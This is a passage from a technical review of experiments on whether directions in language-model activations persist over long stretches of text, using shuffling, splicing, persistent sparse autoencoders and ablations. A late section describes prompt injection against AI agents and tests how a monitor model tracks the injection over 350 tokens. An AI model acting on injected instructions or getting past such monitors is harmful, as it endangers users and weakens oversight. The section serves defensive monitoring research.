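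Shuffling also leaves a model little to carry forward, because the shuffled words of a privacy notice are no longer recognisable as a privacy notice. We would therefore expect the collapse whether the model actively maintains information or passively reflects the text.

Shuffling the words would not remove a simple form of memory, in which an attention head keeps a running average of how legal each word is, with weights that shrink by 4 percent for every token further back. Even with the words in random order, the averages at neighbouring tokens would share most of their terms. The autocorrelation at lag $k$ would be $0.96^k$, which takes 25 tokens to fall below $1/e$. A timescale of 1 after shuffling is therefore evidence against this mechanism, but only if the author shuffled the input and ran the model again. The description suggests this, but it could also fit a shuffle of saved activations,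 which would remove the autocorrelation whatever mechanism produced them.

Cagnetta and Acevedo ran the models on intact text, recorded the activations and SAE features, and then shuffled their positions within each document. Every activation therefore still came from a real context. The shuffle preserves how often a feature is active in a document but destroys the pattern of when it is active.

A feature that is active more often has longer runs by chance. If a feature is active on a fraction $f$ of tokens, independently at each one, its runs have a mean length of $1/(1-f)$. The features had mean frequencies between 0.03 and 0.07, which would give runs of 1.03 to 1.08 tokens by chance. In Gemma 2 2B, the mean run length rose with depth from 1.1 to 1.8 tokens in the original order, but stayed between 1.1 and 1.3 after shuffling within documents. After shuffling across the whole corpus, it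 matched the chance formula. More frequent activation alone therefore does not explain the longer runs in deeper layers.

The same permutation confirms that the plateau in the autocorrelations comes from the document's mean. With $m$ for that mean and $\delta_t$ for a token's deviation from it, as before, the average product of two different tokens in a shuffled document of length $T$ is

$$\frac{1}{T(T-1)}\sum_{s\neq t}\phi_s\cdot\phi_t=\lVert m\rVert^2-\frac{1}{T-1}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2$$

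at every lag. The last term is below 0.01 here, so the shuffled curve is flat at a height of about $\lVert m\rVert^2$.

None of this bears on where the information came from, because the permutation happens after the model has finished.

### Splicing sentences from different documents

A gentler change keeps sentences whole. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) builds texts from sentences in The Pile and never puts two from the same document side by side, so no subject or register continues from one sentence to the next.

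They trained standard SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and asked how long the activation stays raised along a feature's direction after the feature has been active. If $p_j^{(t)}$ is the projection onto the direction of feature $j$ and $f_j^{(t)}$ is the feature's activation, they define

$$R_j(\tau)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t+\tau)}\mid f_j^{(t)}>0\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\mid f_j^{(t)}>0\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}$$

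A value of 1 means the rise is fully intact $\tau$ tokens later, and 0 means the projection is back at its average. In natural documents the median was still clearly above zero at 512 tokens, the longest lag tested, while in spliced text it reached roughly zero well before that. A power-law fit, $\tau^{-\beta}$, gave an exponent of about 0.32 for natural text and 0.87 to 0.92 for spliced text. With those exponents, the rise at 64 tokens would be 26 percent of its one-token value in natural text and 2 to 3 percent in spliced text.

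Part of the gap arises because $R_j$ counts a document's constant offset as persistence, and splicing breaks up the documents. The autocorrelation that Cagnetta and Acevedo use also counts this offset as persistence.

The remaining difference fits both explanations. Under passive reflection, a feature activated by one sentence about cancer research activates again on the next sentence of the same article, but not on a sentence from a car magazine. Under active maintenance, the model carries the subject forward but should also drop it once the text turns to cars.

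A small calculation shows how quickly a model should drop the earlier subject. Suppose the earlier text makes a legal subject ten times as likely as cooking, and each word of a new sentence favours cooking by three to one. After three words, a model that uses both the earlier text and the new sentence gives a legal subject a probability of 27 percent, while one that uses only the new sentence gives it 4 percent. After six words, the figures are 1.4 and 0.14 percent. The models differ visibly for only a few words after each join, but $R_j$ averages over all tokens regardless of their distance from a join.

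Luo and colleagues also tested whether earlier features help reconstruct a later activation. They took the SAE's reconstruction at each token and added a contribution from the features active $\tau$ tokens earlier, with one fitted weight per feature. At a lag of one token, this removed 0.89 and 0.61 percent of the reconstruction error for the two Pythia SAEs and about 0.40 percent for both Gemma SAEs. In Pythia the reduction was still 0.22 and 0.13 percent at 32 tokens, but in Gemma it had fallen to about 0.02 percent by 16 tokens.

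Their control kept the natural activations as targets but took the earlier features from spliced text. The gain then fell slightly below zero, which shows that the extra weights don't help by themselves, but it would be surprising if features from an unrelated text helped. The control doesn't test whether earlier activations in a spliced text help to reconstruct later ones in the same text. The gain on natural text also doesn't require carried information. If a feature is active at token 399 but just misses the SAE's cut-off at token 400, the SAE leaves the feature's contribution at token 400 in the error, and the correction restores some of it, regardless of why the projection stayed high.

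In another test, they joined four sentences on biology, physics, business ethics and government. They compared the tokens using the slow features of their Persistent SAE, a dictionary that adds a decaying memory to each feature. With that memory, tokens from the same sentence were more similar than tokens from different sentences, by 0.57. With only the features' momentary activations, the gap was 0.03 (0.17 against 0.14). This is a single example, and nearly all of the separation came from the SAE's memory, which the language model doesn't have.

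| Manipulation | Preserves | Destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle tokens within a document | The words and their counts | Phrases, clusters of related words, and anything inferred from them | 90th-percentile timescale falls from 17 tokens to 1 |
| Permute saved activations within a document | How often each feature is active; the context behind each activation | When each feature is active | Mean runs of up to 1.8 tokens fall to at most 1.3; autocorrelation becomes flat |
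| Join sentences from different documents | Word order and meaning within sentences | Subject and register shared between sentences | Decay exponent rises from 0.32 to about 0.9 |
| Take earlier features from unrelated text | The activation to be reconstructed | Its link to its own past | Gain of 0.4 to 0.9 percent at lag 1 disappears |

Natural text contains distant information worth carrying across positions. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) measured how much each additional token of context improves next-token prediction, using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on ten corpora from six language families. The gain falls roughly as $1/d$ with distance $d$, is spread over many earlier sentences, and disappears with random tokens. If the law held exactly, every doubling of the context would add the same total gain, so the text 100 to 200 tokens back would help as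 much as the text 10 to 20 tokens back. But a model could get all of this benefit by retrieving earlier information when needed, without any persistent direction.

### Emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A person who has had bad news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Fiction and dialogue can therefore help separate a lasting state from local content, and Sofroniew and colleagues used them to study Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the activations from the fiftieth token of each story onwards, then subtracted the average across all emotions to get a vector for that emotion.

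The emotion vectors were generally most active where the story expressed the emotion or gave grounds for inferring it, even though averaging over a whole story would pick up a character's lasting state as readily as a passing expression of it. In dialogue, the active vectors changed with the speaker. When a frantic user wrote to the Assistant, the "calm" vector was inactive on the user's message and active on the Assistant's calm reply.

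Another test used 16 texts that gave two people different emotions and then mentioned both again. When a word such as "her" referred back to the calm person, activation of the vector for calm was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while activation for the other person's emotion stayed low. This pattern would be expected if the model retrieves a person's emotion on demand, when the text refers to that person again.

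Sofroniew and colleagues then looked for a direction that encodes a speaker's emotion at every token, whether or not it matters at that moment. They generated dialogues in which a preamble describes a character's emotion and the character's own words may or may not show it. A linear classifier, trained on all the conditions together, had to pick the right emotion out of 15, where chance is 6.7 percent. On held-out dialogues it scored as follows:

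| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides the emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |

Sofroniew and colleagues were reluctant to treat these numbers as evidence of a lasting state. When they ran the classifier's directions over a large set of natural documents, the activations were very low, and the passages with the highest activations had little discernible emotional content. They suspect that the classifier had learned quirks of the generated dialogues.

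The accuracies support that suspicion, since the classifier did worse when characters expressed their emotion than when they hid it. The neutral-topic condition comes closest to removing the local evidence and has the lowest score, but even there the wording may reveal the emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) followed a similar protocol, with stories written under instructions not to name the emotion. It represented each story by averaging static word vectors, which are the same for a given word in every context. These averages predicted the correct emotion out of 12 in 41 to 51 percent of stories, compared with 8.3 percent for uniform guessing. A fairer test of the dialogues would keep a character's words fixed and change only the preamble.

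The negative result on natural documents also has a weakness, because it relies partly on inspecting the passages with the highest activations. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found that at least 52 percent of ordinary emotion vectors peaked on tokens with no conceptual content of their own. Even when a document contained the emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1 percent of the time. Top passages can therefore look messy even when a direction does encode an emotion.

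Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that if Claude's Assistant seems to stay in one mood throughout a conversation, the model may be activating similar emotion concepts afresh at each token, perhaps by attending to earlier tokens. They do not rule out a lasting representation that their methods missed, which they think would probably be nonlinear or stored in the keys and values at earlier positions. Their results are therefore good evidence that these particular vectors follow the current passage, but weaker evidence that no lasting representation exists.

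### The same passage after different contexts

The most direct test is to give the model the same passage after different preceding text, using a passage that contains no evidence about the variable. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) did this with recurrent networks. One of them, which read text character by character, processed the endings of 77 long sentences after their own beginnings and after randomly chosen segments. Because the endings were identical, any difference in a unit's activation had to come from the context, and how quickly the difference faded gave the unit's timescale.

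The same comparison works for a direction $d$ in a transformer. Let $N$ be the parking paragraph, placed after either the legal clauses or a recipe of equal length, and let $h_k$ be the activation at its $k$-th token:

$$D(k)=\mathbb{E}\big[d\cdot h_k(\text{legal},N)-d\cdot h_k(\text{recipe},N)\big]$$

If local evidence means the last $w$ tokens, $D(k)$ should be zero once $k$ exceeds $w$ under passive reflection, but stay positive under active maintenance. Its size also matters, because attention carries a little of the context into almost every position. Suppose the projection averages 5 in legal clauses and 1 in recipes, and the parking paragraph scores 2.2 after the notice and 1.2 after the recipe. The difference of 1.0 is a quarter of the gap of 4, so about a quarter of the signal remains without local support.

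Sofroniew and colleagues ran a small version of this test. A user says a ten-year marriage has been going either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In early layers, the activation of the "happy" vector differed between versions mainly at the changed word. In late layers, the difference continued into the shared sentence, peaked at "throwing", and persisted at a low level through the rest of the description. It was large again just before the Assistant's reply.

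With a window of a few tokens, this counts as active maintenance. But the party sentence is only fifteen words long, so a window of twenty tokens would include the changed word at most positions in the sentence. The sentence also isn't neutral, because a party means something different in a troubled marriage. The model may be using the earlier information to reinterpret the words in front of it, without keeping that information active for its own sake. A paragraph about parking gives it less to reinterpret.

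A neutral passage may contain evidence that nobody noticed, such as a formal turn of phrase. If a classifier on static word vectors can identify the paragraph as part of a legal notice from its text alone, the paragraph isn't neutral. Such evidence matters most when comparing projections from different paragraphs, since identical wording cancels out of $D(k)$. The paragraph may also fit one context better than the other, so that the model treats it as the start of a new document after the recipe. Using several contexts of each kind, and some directions unrelated to register, would show whether the difference is specific to legal text. Even if $D(k)$ is zero, the model may still retrieve the information from the earlier context when a later prediction requires it.

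### Text that conflicts with its context

In a conflict test, the nearby words conflict with the earlier context, as when a recipe interrupts the legal notice. If the model only reflects the text in front of it, the direction should take the same value as it would for that recipe anywhere else, whereas active maintenance should shift the value towards the earlier context. Strong local evidence soon overwhelms this shift, as it does after a splice, so the conflicting words should be only weak evidence, or the analysis should concentrate on the first few of them. The value could also shift away from the earlier context if the model responds to the contrast, in which case a null result would be weak evidence against maintenance.

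*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) created a conflict by instructing models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". On the sentence's tokens, activations in certain layers aligned with the vector for the unrelated word. The alignment was weaker, but still above baseline, when the models were told not to think about the word. The basic result held in every model tested.

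*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) extended this to a model that also processes images. The model was given a picture of one object and told either to imagine a second object or not to think about it. It then produced the fixed sentence "This is a photo of a", followed by the pictured object's name. In layers 37 to 61, alignment with the second object's direction was higher under "imagine" than under the other instruction for 95 to 99 percent of concepts. Both instructions name the second object, so its mention alone can't explain the difference. For a third, unrelated concept, the share was 35 to 59 percent.

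These experiments are the clearest cases so far of a direction staying active where the words being written do not support it. They show that transformers can do this over the length of a sentence when the prompt includes an instruction to do so. They leave open whether a model does the same for the register of a web page, over hundreds of tokens and without an instruction. If the window counted as local text were long enough to include the instruction, the instruction itself would be local evidence for the direction. The experiments also did not start with directions chosen for their persistence in ordinary text.

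### Paraphrase and sentence order

Paraphrase tests whether a direction depends on particular words. An experimenter could rewrite the notice's middle clauses in plain English, with "under" in place of "pursuant to", and leave the title and opening clauses alone. The direction's value will fall in the rewritten clauses if it responds passively to legal vocabulary, and stay high if the model is actively maintaining it. But the value could also stay high because the rewritten clauses still deal with liability and jurisdiction, and the model may recognise legal content without legal vocabulary. Paraphrase alone can distinguish a response to words from a response to meaning, but both can depend only on the local text. Comparing the same rewritten clauses after a legal opening and after a recipe would remove that ambiguity.

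Changing the order of whole sentences preserves their wording and the document's overall content. The most useful reordering moves the parking paragraph to the top of the notice, before the title. Because a transformer cannot attend forwards, the model then has no legal text to draw on when it processes that paragraph. Apart from the first few words, the projection should be the same as in the original place under passive reflection, and lower under active maintenance. Position is a confound, since the first tokens of any text have unusual activations. Starting the moved version with an unrelated passage as long as the text that originally preceded the parking paragraph would keep the paragraph at its original position, still with no legal text before it.

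## Inspecting persistent features and the passages that activate them

To build a neutral passage for a direction, an experimenter has to know what the direction encodes. This was known in advance for the privacy notice, but a direction found by a search has no label. Experimenters usually label one by running the model over a large collection of text and looking for what the passages with the highest projections have in common. The same passages may also help explain why the direction persists. Passive reflection is enough to explain the activity if the words around every active token support the label. If the direction is sometimes active where the surrounding words don't support the label, the model may be maintaining the information.

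### What the slow directions respond to

The study that found slow directions in Gemma-2-2B inspected them on its 500 validation pages. For each direction, it kept every run of at least eight consecutive tokens whose projection values were in the top 5 percent. It then counted the pages with at least one such run, so that a single repetitive page could not dominate the result.

Directions sampled from the slow subspace had long runs on a median of 126 of the 500 pages, compared with 18 for directions sampled from the span of the top 31 PCA directions. The median was in the low single digits for larger PCA subspaces and for random directions. Each median is over only ten directions, but the slow directions varied little, with a 10th percentile of 106 pages.

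The page count is mostly another measure of persistence. If each token independently had a 5 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, the probability of eight tokens in a row exceeding it from a given position would be $0.05^8$, or about 4 in 100 billion. The expected number of such runs in all 512,000 tokens would be about 0.00002. Nearly any run is therefore a sign of persistence, whatever causes it.

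The author labelled each direction by looking at passages from both ends of its range and summarising the patterns that recurred. Most of these patterns involved register, subject area, formatting, the templates of particular websites, or leftover text from web scraping. The label "legal and privacy boilerplate", for example, means only that many of the extreme passages were in that style. The author concludes that on web text the slow subspace mostly tracks lasting properties of documents, and that this is not yet evidence for clean semantic features or reasoning variables.

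The author also writes that the directions behave like "held state", which could be mistaken for a claim that the model actively maintains a value. The author is contrasting a steady value with a running one, such as a count that the model updates as it reads. A network that recognised legal phrasing afresh at every token would also produce a steady value. As a next test, the author proposes comparing each projection with a labelled quantity in the text. This would separate steady values from running ones but would not show where either came from.

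### Why labels are cheap

The author warns that the top tokens of any direction suggest a plausible story. This is largely a result of selecting only the 12 highest positions out of 512,000, or about one in 43,000. Activations cluster by word, phrase and document, so the top positions tend to come from the clusters furthest along the direction, and they can resemble one another even if the direction is random. For slow directions, the 12 top passages also came from a median of only 7 different pages, so a label that fits all 12 may rest on 7 independent examples.

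Far fewer labels pass under stricter rules. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 random features from each of several SAEs trained on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model from Alibaba. For each feature, they took ten strongly activating passages, each from a different document. A feature passed if at least six of the passages shared a stable meaning or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, was enough to explain them. Only 17.2 percent of a standard SAE's features passed.

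A label can also fit every top passage and still be wrong about what the feature detects. A feature that is active on "wait" in passages where someone abandons a plan might detect the change of plan or just the word. Wang and colleagues rewrote such passages to remove the verbal cues but keep the change of plan. The features they had chosen from two token-level SAEs detected the change of plan in under 5 percent of the rewritten passages. A feature from an SAE trained on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens detected it in 66 percent.

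### Looking for passages without local support

Ranking passages by activation is a poor way to find those that distinguish the two explanations. In the earlier numerical example, the evidence of active maintenance was a projection of 2.2 in the parking paragraph, well below the average of 5 in the legal clauses. A list of top passages would contain only legal clauses, where both explanations predict high activity.

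An inspector should therefore choose positions by their text and only then look at the activations. One way is to collect positions where the last $w$ tokens give no hint of the document's register, and compare the projection across types of document:

$$\Delta_w=\mathbb{E}\big[d\cdot h_t \mid \text{no local evidence, legal document}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[d\cdot h_t \mid \text{no local evidence, other document}\big]$$

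This is the natural-text version of the comparison $D(k)$ between contexts, and each explanation predicts the same result here as it does for $D(k)$. It needs no artificial splices, but the passages in the two groups are no longer identical, so the result depends on whether the "no local evidence" label is right.

That label is hard to get right, because text can reveal its source without obvious keywords. Wang and colleagues took pairs of neighbouring chunks from the same document that shared at most a tenth of their combined vocabulary. The model processed each chunk separately, so no information could pass between them. Given one chunk, their best SAE still ranked the other among the top five candidates 77.0 percent of the time. Two passages with few words in common can therefore supply much of the same evidence, and a human reader or language model judge could easily mislabel the second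 as neutral.

The same set-up gives a baseline for passive reflection. Wang and colleagues measured how much more often a feature is active in both of two adjacent chunks than in both of two chunks from different documents. The model processed each chunk separately, so it cannot have carried information from one to the other, and the excess must come from what the chunks have in common. If the excess grew when the model processed both chunks in one pass, the growth would be due to attention across the boundary.

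### Training SAEs to find lasting features

A standard SAE processes each token separately, and many of its features respond to particular words or punctuation. Several groups have therefore trained dictionaries to favor features that persist across tokens, which makes such features easier to find and label. However, this training may itself produce some of the persistence.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, divide the dictionary into a high-level fifth and a low-level remainder. The high-level features must reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, and the low-level features fill in what is missing. An additional loss term makes the high-level features agree on adjacent tokens. If $z_t^{(i)}$ is the vector of high-level features at token $t$ of the $i$-th sample in a training batch, and $s$ is cosine similarity, the term is

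$$-\log\frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_j \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

averaged over the batch, plus a mirror-image term. The loss is low if a token's features resemble those of the token just before it more than they resemble features from other samples. Without the comparison to other samples, the features could satisfy the loss by never changing at all.

The trained SAE's high-level features cluster by subject and by the passage a token comes from, while its low-level features cluster more by part of speech. This makes the SAE suitable for looking for document-level information, but its loss rewards agreement between neighbouring tokens whatever the cause.

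The split between high-level and low-level features doesn't always sort them by persistence, either. Bhalla and colleagues measured how abruptly features change between neighbouring tokens, with lower scores meaning smoother features. On Pythia-160M, the high-level group scored 0.09 and the low-level group 0.17. Luo and colleagues trained their own version on the same model and found the reverse order, with 0.18 for the high-level group and 0.11 for the low-level group. On Gemma-2-2B, both teams found the high-level group smoother.

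A trained Temporal SAE encodes each token separately, so if one of its features stays active across tokens, the cause must be in the model's activations. Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question, and plotted the eight most active features. Most switched on and off at the joins, but some stayed active into later, unrelated passages. The researchers suggest that the model may be retaining past context.

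This kind of activity would count towards active maintenance, but it comes from one sequence, and some of the labels are broad. For example, "Historical literature and academic writing" fits both Darwin's letter and the encyclopedia article. Running the later passages without the earlier ones would show whether the features depend on the earlier text.

Lubana and colleagues use Temporal Feature Analysis to split activations into a predictable part and a novel part. The predictable part is a weighted average of the encoded activations at earlier positions, and the novel part is an ordinary sparse code for the remainder.

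The predictable part follows slow changes in the activations. Lubana and colleagues split the activations into slow-changing and fast-changing halves and measured each half's similarity to each code on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictable part scored 0.75 with the slow half and 0.18 with the fast half, while standard SAEs scored about 0.36 with the slow half and 0.54 with the fast half. In 50 synthetic stories with distinct events, the predictable part was much more similar between tokens in the same event than between tokens in different events.

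Some of this slowness may come from the method. An average over many earlier tokens changes little from one token to the next, because consecutive averages share most of their terms. A fair comparison would average a standard SAE's features in a similar way and check how much smoother they become.

Lubana and colleagues also studied a task that requires information the current word lacks. They assigned everyday words to the points of a small graph and gave the model a random walk of 500 words along its edges. The graph was arbitrary, so the model could learn which words were neighbours only from the walk. Its predictions came to follow the graph, and the predictable part of its activations reproduced the graph's layout. This shows that the model gathered information from earlier text. But the current position on the graph changes with every word, so the result doesn't involve a direction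 that stays active over a long passage.

### Persistent SAEs

Luo and colleagues give every feature a memory and let training decide how long it lasts. At token $t$, the encoder produces a sparse activation $a_j^{(t)}$ for feature $j$. The SAE mixes it with a stored state,

$$h_j^{(t)}=\lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)}+(1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)}$$

and reconstructs the model's activation from the states of all features. (The letter $h$ stands here for the SAE's state, not for the residual stream.) The coefficient $\lambda_j$ lies between 0 and 0.999. At 0 the feature has no memory, and at 0.9 its state loses a tenth of its value at every token unless the encoder renews it.

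Most features retained little of their state from one token to the next. In Pythia-160M, the median learned coefficient was 0.125, which leaves an eighth of the state after one token. The median tended to be higher in larger models and reached 0.338 in Pythia-12B. Increasing the training sequence length from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median for Pythia-160M only from 0.122 to 0.151.

The language model may still hold a piece of information when the feature for it has a low coefficient. If attention writes "legal notice" into the residual stream at every position, the encoder can detect it each time without carrying anything over. Carrying activations over helps the SAE partly because training limits the encoder to about 20 new activations per token on average and doesn't count the ones carried over, so carrying over a lasting feature leaves room for others. Even so, the features with higher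 coefficients do point along directions where the model's own activation stays raised for longer.

Luo and colleagues call the 1 percent of features with the highest coefficients slow and the lower half fast. They had gpt-4o-mini explain each feature from the contexts that activated it most strongly, then use the explanation to predict the feature's activity in new contexts. On Gemma-2-2B, the explanations scored 0.79 for slow features and 0.89 for fast ones. Fast features tend to match specific strings, such as a JavaScript function call or "U.S. Pat. No.", while slow features follow broad subjects such as cosmology or population studies of cancer.

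A feature may score lower because its label describes a broad subject, which is harder to match to individual tokens than a fixed string. The score also uses the new activations $a_j^{(t)}$, not the stored state, and for a slow feature these may be only occasional refreshes. A lower score could also mean that the feature is active where the text doesn't support its label, but the first two explanations are simpler. The judge worked with contexts of 1,024 tokens, so even a correct prediction doesn't show whether the evidence was near or far. Comparing the judge's scores when it sees only the last 20 tokens with its scores for the full context would be more informative.

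The published examples include no obvious case of a feature being active without support from the text. The passage for the slow weather feature mentions global warming and El Niño, and the one for Banach spaces contains the words "Banach space". But these are strong examples chosen to illustrate the labels, so we couldn't expect them to show unsupported activity. One fast feature responds to the legal terms of software licences, although its coefficient of about 0.001 means it has practically no memory.

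Slow features were also active at punctuation and conjunctions more often than the frequency of those tokens would predict, while fast features were disproportionately active at nouns. A comma has no topic of its own, so a topic feature active there must draw on other tokens through attention. This makes punctuation a plausible place for relays, as in the film reviews where sentiment collected at the commas. But the model may be able to infer the topic from other words in the same sentence.

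### How much of the persistence comes from the SAE

The stored state of a slow feature is much smoother than the new activations that feed it. In Gemma-2-2B, the slow features scored 0.034 for abruptness in their states and 0.263 in their new activations, which were more abrupt than those of the fast features (0.202). Nearly all of the smoothness therefore comes from the SAE's averaging, which also produced most of the separation between subjects in the four-sentence splice described earlier.

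Luo and colleagues also joined segments of exam questions on different subjects and trained classifiers to identify the current subject at each token. As a control, they took a standard SAE and averaged its features over time without retraining its encoder. The language model's activations were the same in every case. A subject score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Representation of Gemma-2-2B's activations | Variance explained | Subject score, 1% of features | Subject score, all features |
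|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Standard SAE, averaged with $\lambda=0.9$ | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Standard SAE, averaged with learned $\lambda_j$ | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE, slowest features first | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Joint training helps by concentrating the subject in a small set of features while keeping the reconstruction accurate. But when the classifier can use all the features, averaging a standard SAE's output raises its score from 0.79 to 0.91, which is higher than the Persistent SAE's score. A memory added outside the language model can therefore make the subject much easier to decode.

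Suppose each token gives a score that averages +1 for one subject and −1 for another, with independent noise of standard deviation 3. The sign of a single score is right 63 percent of the time. A running average with $\lambda=0.9$ multiplies the noise by $\sqrt{(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)}$, about 0.23, so its sign is right 93 percent of the time once the subject has lasted for a few dozen tokens. This gain comes entirely from combining local evidence, so it would appear even if the model carried nothing forward.

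### A prompt injection and the following 350 tokens

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in an email, web page or other text that an AI agent will read. The agent may act on it hundreds of tokens later, so a monitor has to keep track of the attack in the meantime. Luo and colleagues used this as a test of slow features. They had a separate model, Gemma-2-2B, act as the monitor and read recorded runs of agents based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks. They kept only failed attacks, so that the monitor could not recognise an attack from an obviously malicious action.

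A linear probe was trained at the last token of the untrusted text to tell runs with an injection from harmless ones. It was then applied, without retraining, at points up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and standard SAEs gave the strongest signal at the start, but it fell towards chance, while slow features retained a clearer signal at longer distances. A fixed probe can fail because the direction that represents the information has changed, so the decline in the fast-feature and standard-SAE signals doesn't prove that the monitor had lost the information.

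Luo and colleagues hypothesise that the slow signal survives for two reasons. The SAE retains part of its old state, and the same features also become active again because the monitor's own activations still reflect the injection. The update rule allows an exact separation of old state and new activity. If the untrusted text ends at token $t_0$, the state of a feature $k$ tokens later is

$$h^{(t_0+k)}=\lambda^k h^{(t_0)}+(1-\lambda)\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda^{k-i}a^{(t_0+i)}$$

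The first term is the SAE's memory of the injection, and the second is everything the encoder has added since.

The size of the first term depends heavily on $\lambda$. Among the slow Gemma features that Luo and colleagues list as examples, the highest $\lambda$ is 0.918. A feature with that value keeps 1.4 percent of its state after 50 tokens and practically nothing after 350, while one at the upper limit of 0.999 would keep 70 percent after 350. The probe used all 164 slow features, so its long-range signal could come from a few with very long memories. Setting the states to zero at the end of the untrusted text and rerunning the probe would show how much of the signal depends on memory from before that point.

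New activity after the injection wouldn't show active maintenance either. The later text may differ between attacked and harmless runs, for example if the agent remarks on a suspicious instruction before continuing its task. The encoder could then detect the attack again from nearby words. To rule this out, we would have to run the monitor on the same continuation after an injection and after harmless text.

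Luo and colleagues also tested whether the slow features affect the monitor's judgement. They cut each run off at a chosen distance after the untrusted text and added a question asking whether to flag it for prompt injection. From the 128 features with the largest probe weights, they built a single direction $v$. At the last token of the question, they added $v$ to the residual stream at layer 12, or subtracted it, scaled to 10 percent of the activation's length. With $s$ as the monitor's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", they calculated

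$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[s(x+\alpha v)-s(x-\alpha v)\big]$$

where $x$ is the activation at that token and $\alpha$ sets the scale. The direction from slow features had the largest and most consistently positive effect at every distance, while those from standard SAEs had small or negative effects.

The SAE's memory can't explain this result, because the experimenters changed the monitor's own activations. The monitor's later layers respond to the direction when it is present. But the experimenters added it at the token where the monitor answers, so the effect would be just as strong at 350 tokens if the monitor had kept no information about the injection. The result therefore doesn't show that the information lasted until then or that the monitor normally uses this direction to answer.

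The test also concerns only the monitor. Luo and colleagues state that they have not shown that persistent states affect the original agent's actions.

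## Removing a direction from saved activations and from the running model

Adding a direction at the token where a model answers can't show whether the model had kept the information until then. Removing the direction from earlier positions could show this, provided that the model goes on to process the later text without it. For a unit direction $d$, removal means subtracting the activation's projection:

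$$\tilde h_t = h_t - (d\cdot h_t)\,d$$

To remove a subspace, the experimenter subtracts the activation's component along each of a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span it. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix $B$, the result is $\tilde h_t = h_t - BB^\top h_t$.

In offline removal, the experimenter applies this formula to saved activations and recalculates a statistic such as the timescale. The model has already finished running, so the removal cannot affect its computation. In an in-run ablation, the experimenter applies the formula while the model is processing the text, so later layers and later positions work with the altered activations. Changes in what they compute can show whether they depended on the removed direction.

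### Removal from saved activations

The study that found slow directions in Gemma-2-2B also used offline removal to check whether those directions account for nearly all the persistence in layer 12. It searched for slow directions separately on 3,200 pages and on another 800. The first search supplied directions to remove, and the second supplied 128 test directions, whose 90th-percentile timescale was 19 to 20 tokens. Removing 256 slow directions eliminated almost all of this persistence. Removing the top 256 PCA directions worked just as well, while removing 256 random directions made almost no difference.

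For a test direction $p$, the calculation amounts to

$$p\cdot(h_t - BB^\top h_t) = (p - BB^\top p)\cdot h_t$$

Removing the subspace from every activation is therefore the same as leaving the activations alone and measuring along only the part of $p$ that lies outside the subspace. A random 256-dimensional subspace of a 2,304-dimensional space contains on average only a ninth of the squared length of any direction, so removing it leaves most of $p$. Removing the slow subspace takes out the slow part of $p$ and leaves the fast part.

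The PCA result shows that the collapse isn't specific to removing slow directions. The top 256 PCA directions contain only about half of the slow subspace, but removing them breaks up the combinations of components that make the subspace's directions slow.

The author fixed the test directions before removing anything. A new search in the remaining 2,048 dimensions might find slow directions that they missed, so the collapse doesn't prove that no persistence is left.

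Cagnetta and Acevedo removed individual SAE features from the saved activations of five models, using the deepest layer for which an SAE was available. They took the 500 longest runs among the layer's 400 most persistent features, with at most two runs per feature. If a feature was active from position $s$ to position $e$, they removed its direction from $s$ to $e-1$ and left $e$ unchanged. Then they calculated how far the average product with the activation at $e$ had fallen. On The Pile, the falls were:

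| Model | One persistent feature | Three persistent features | All active features | Non-persistent control | One persistent feature, compared with token $e+1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.9% | 7.5% | 58.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.2% | 6.2% | 53.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 12.2% | 18.0% | 43.7% | 0.7% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.4% | 5.6% | 68.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 20.3% | 65.8% | 0.2% | 4.2% |

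Results on Wikipedia text were similar. Across both collections, one persistent feature accounted for 3 to 13 percent of the autocorrelation, and all active features together accounted for 44 to 68 percent. The rest remains partly because the SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly. Cagnetta and Acevedo say the figures for one and three features are the largest they obtained, so a typical feature may account for less.

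The sign of the result follows almost entirely from how they chose the features. If $w$ is the feature's direction, scaled to unit length, the change in the product is

$$(\tilde\phi_t - \phi_t)\cdot\phi_e = -(w\cdot\phi_t)(w\cdot\phi_e)$$

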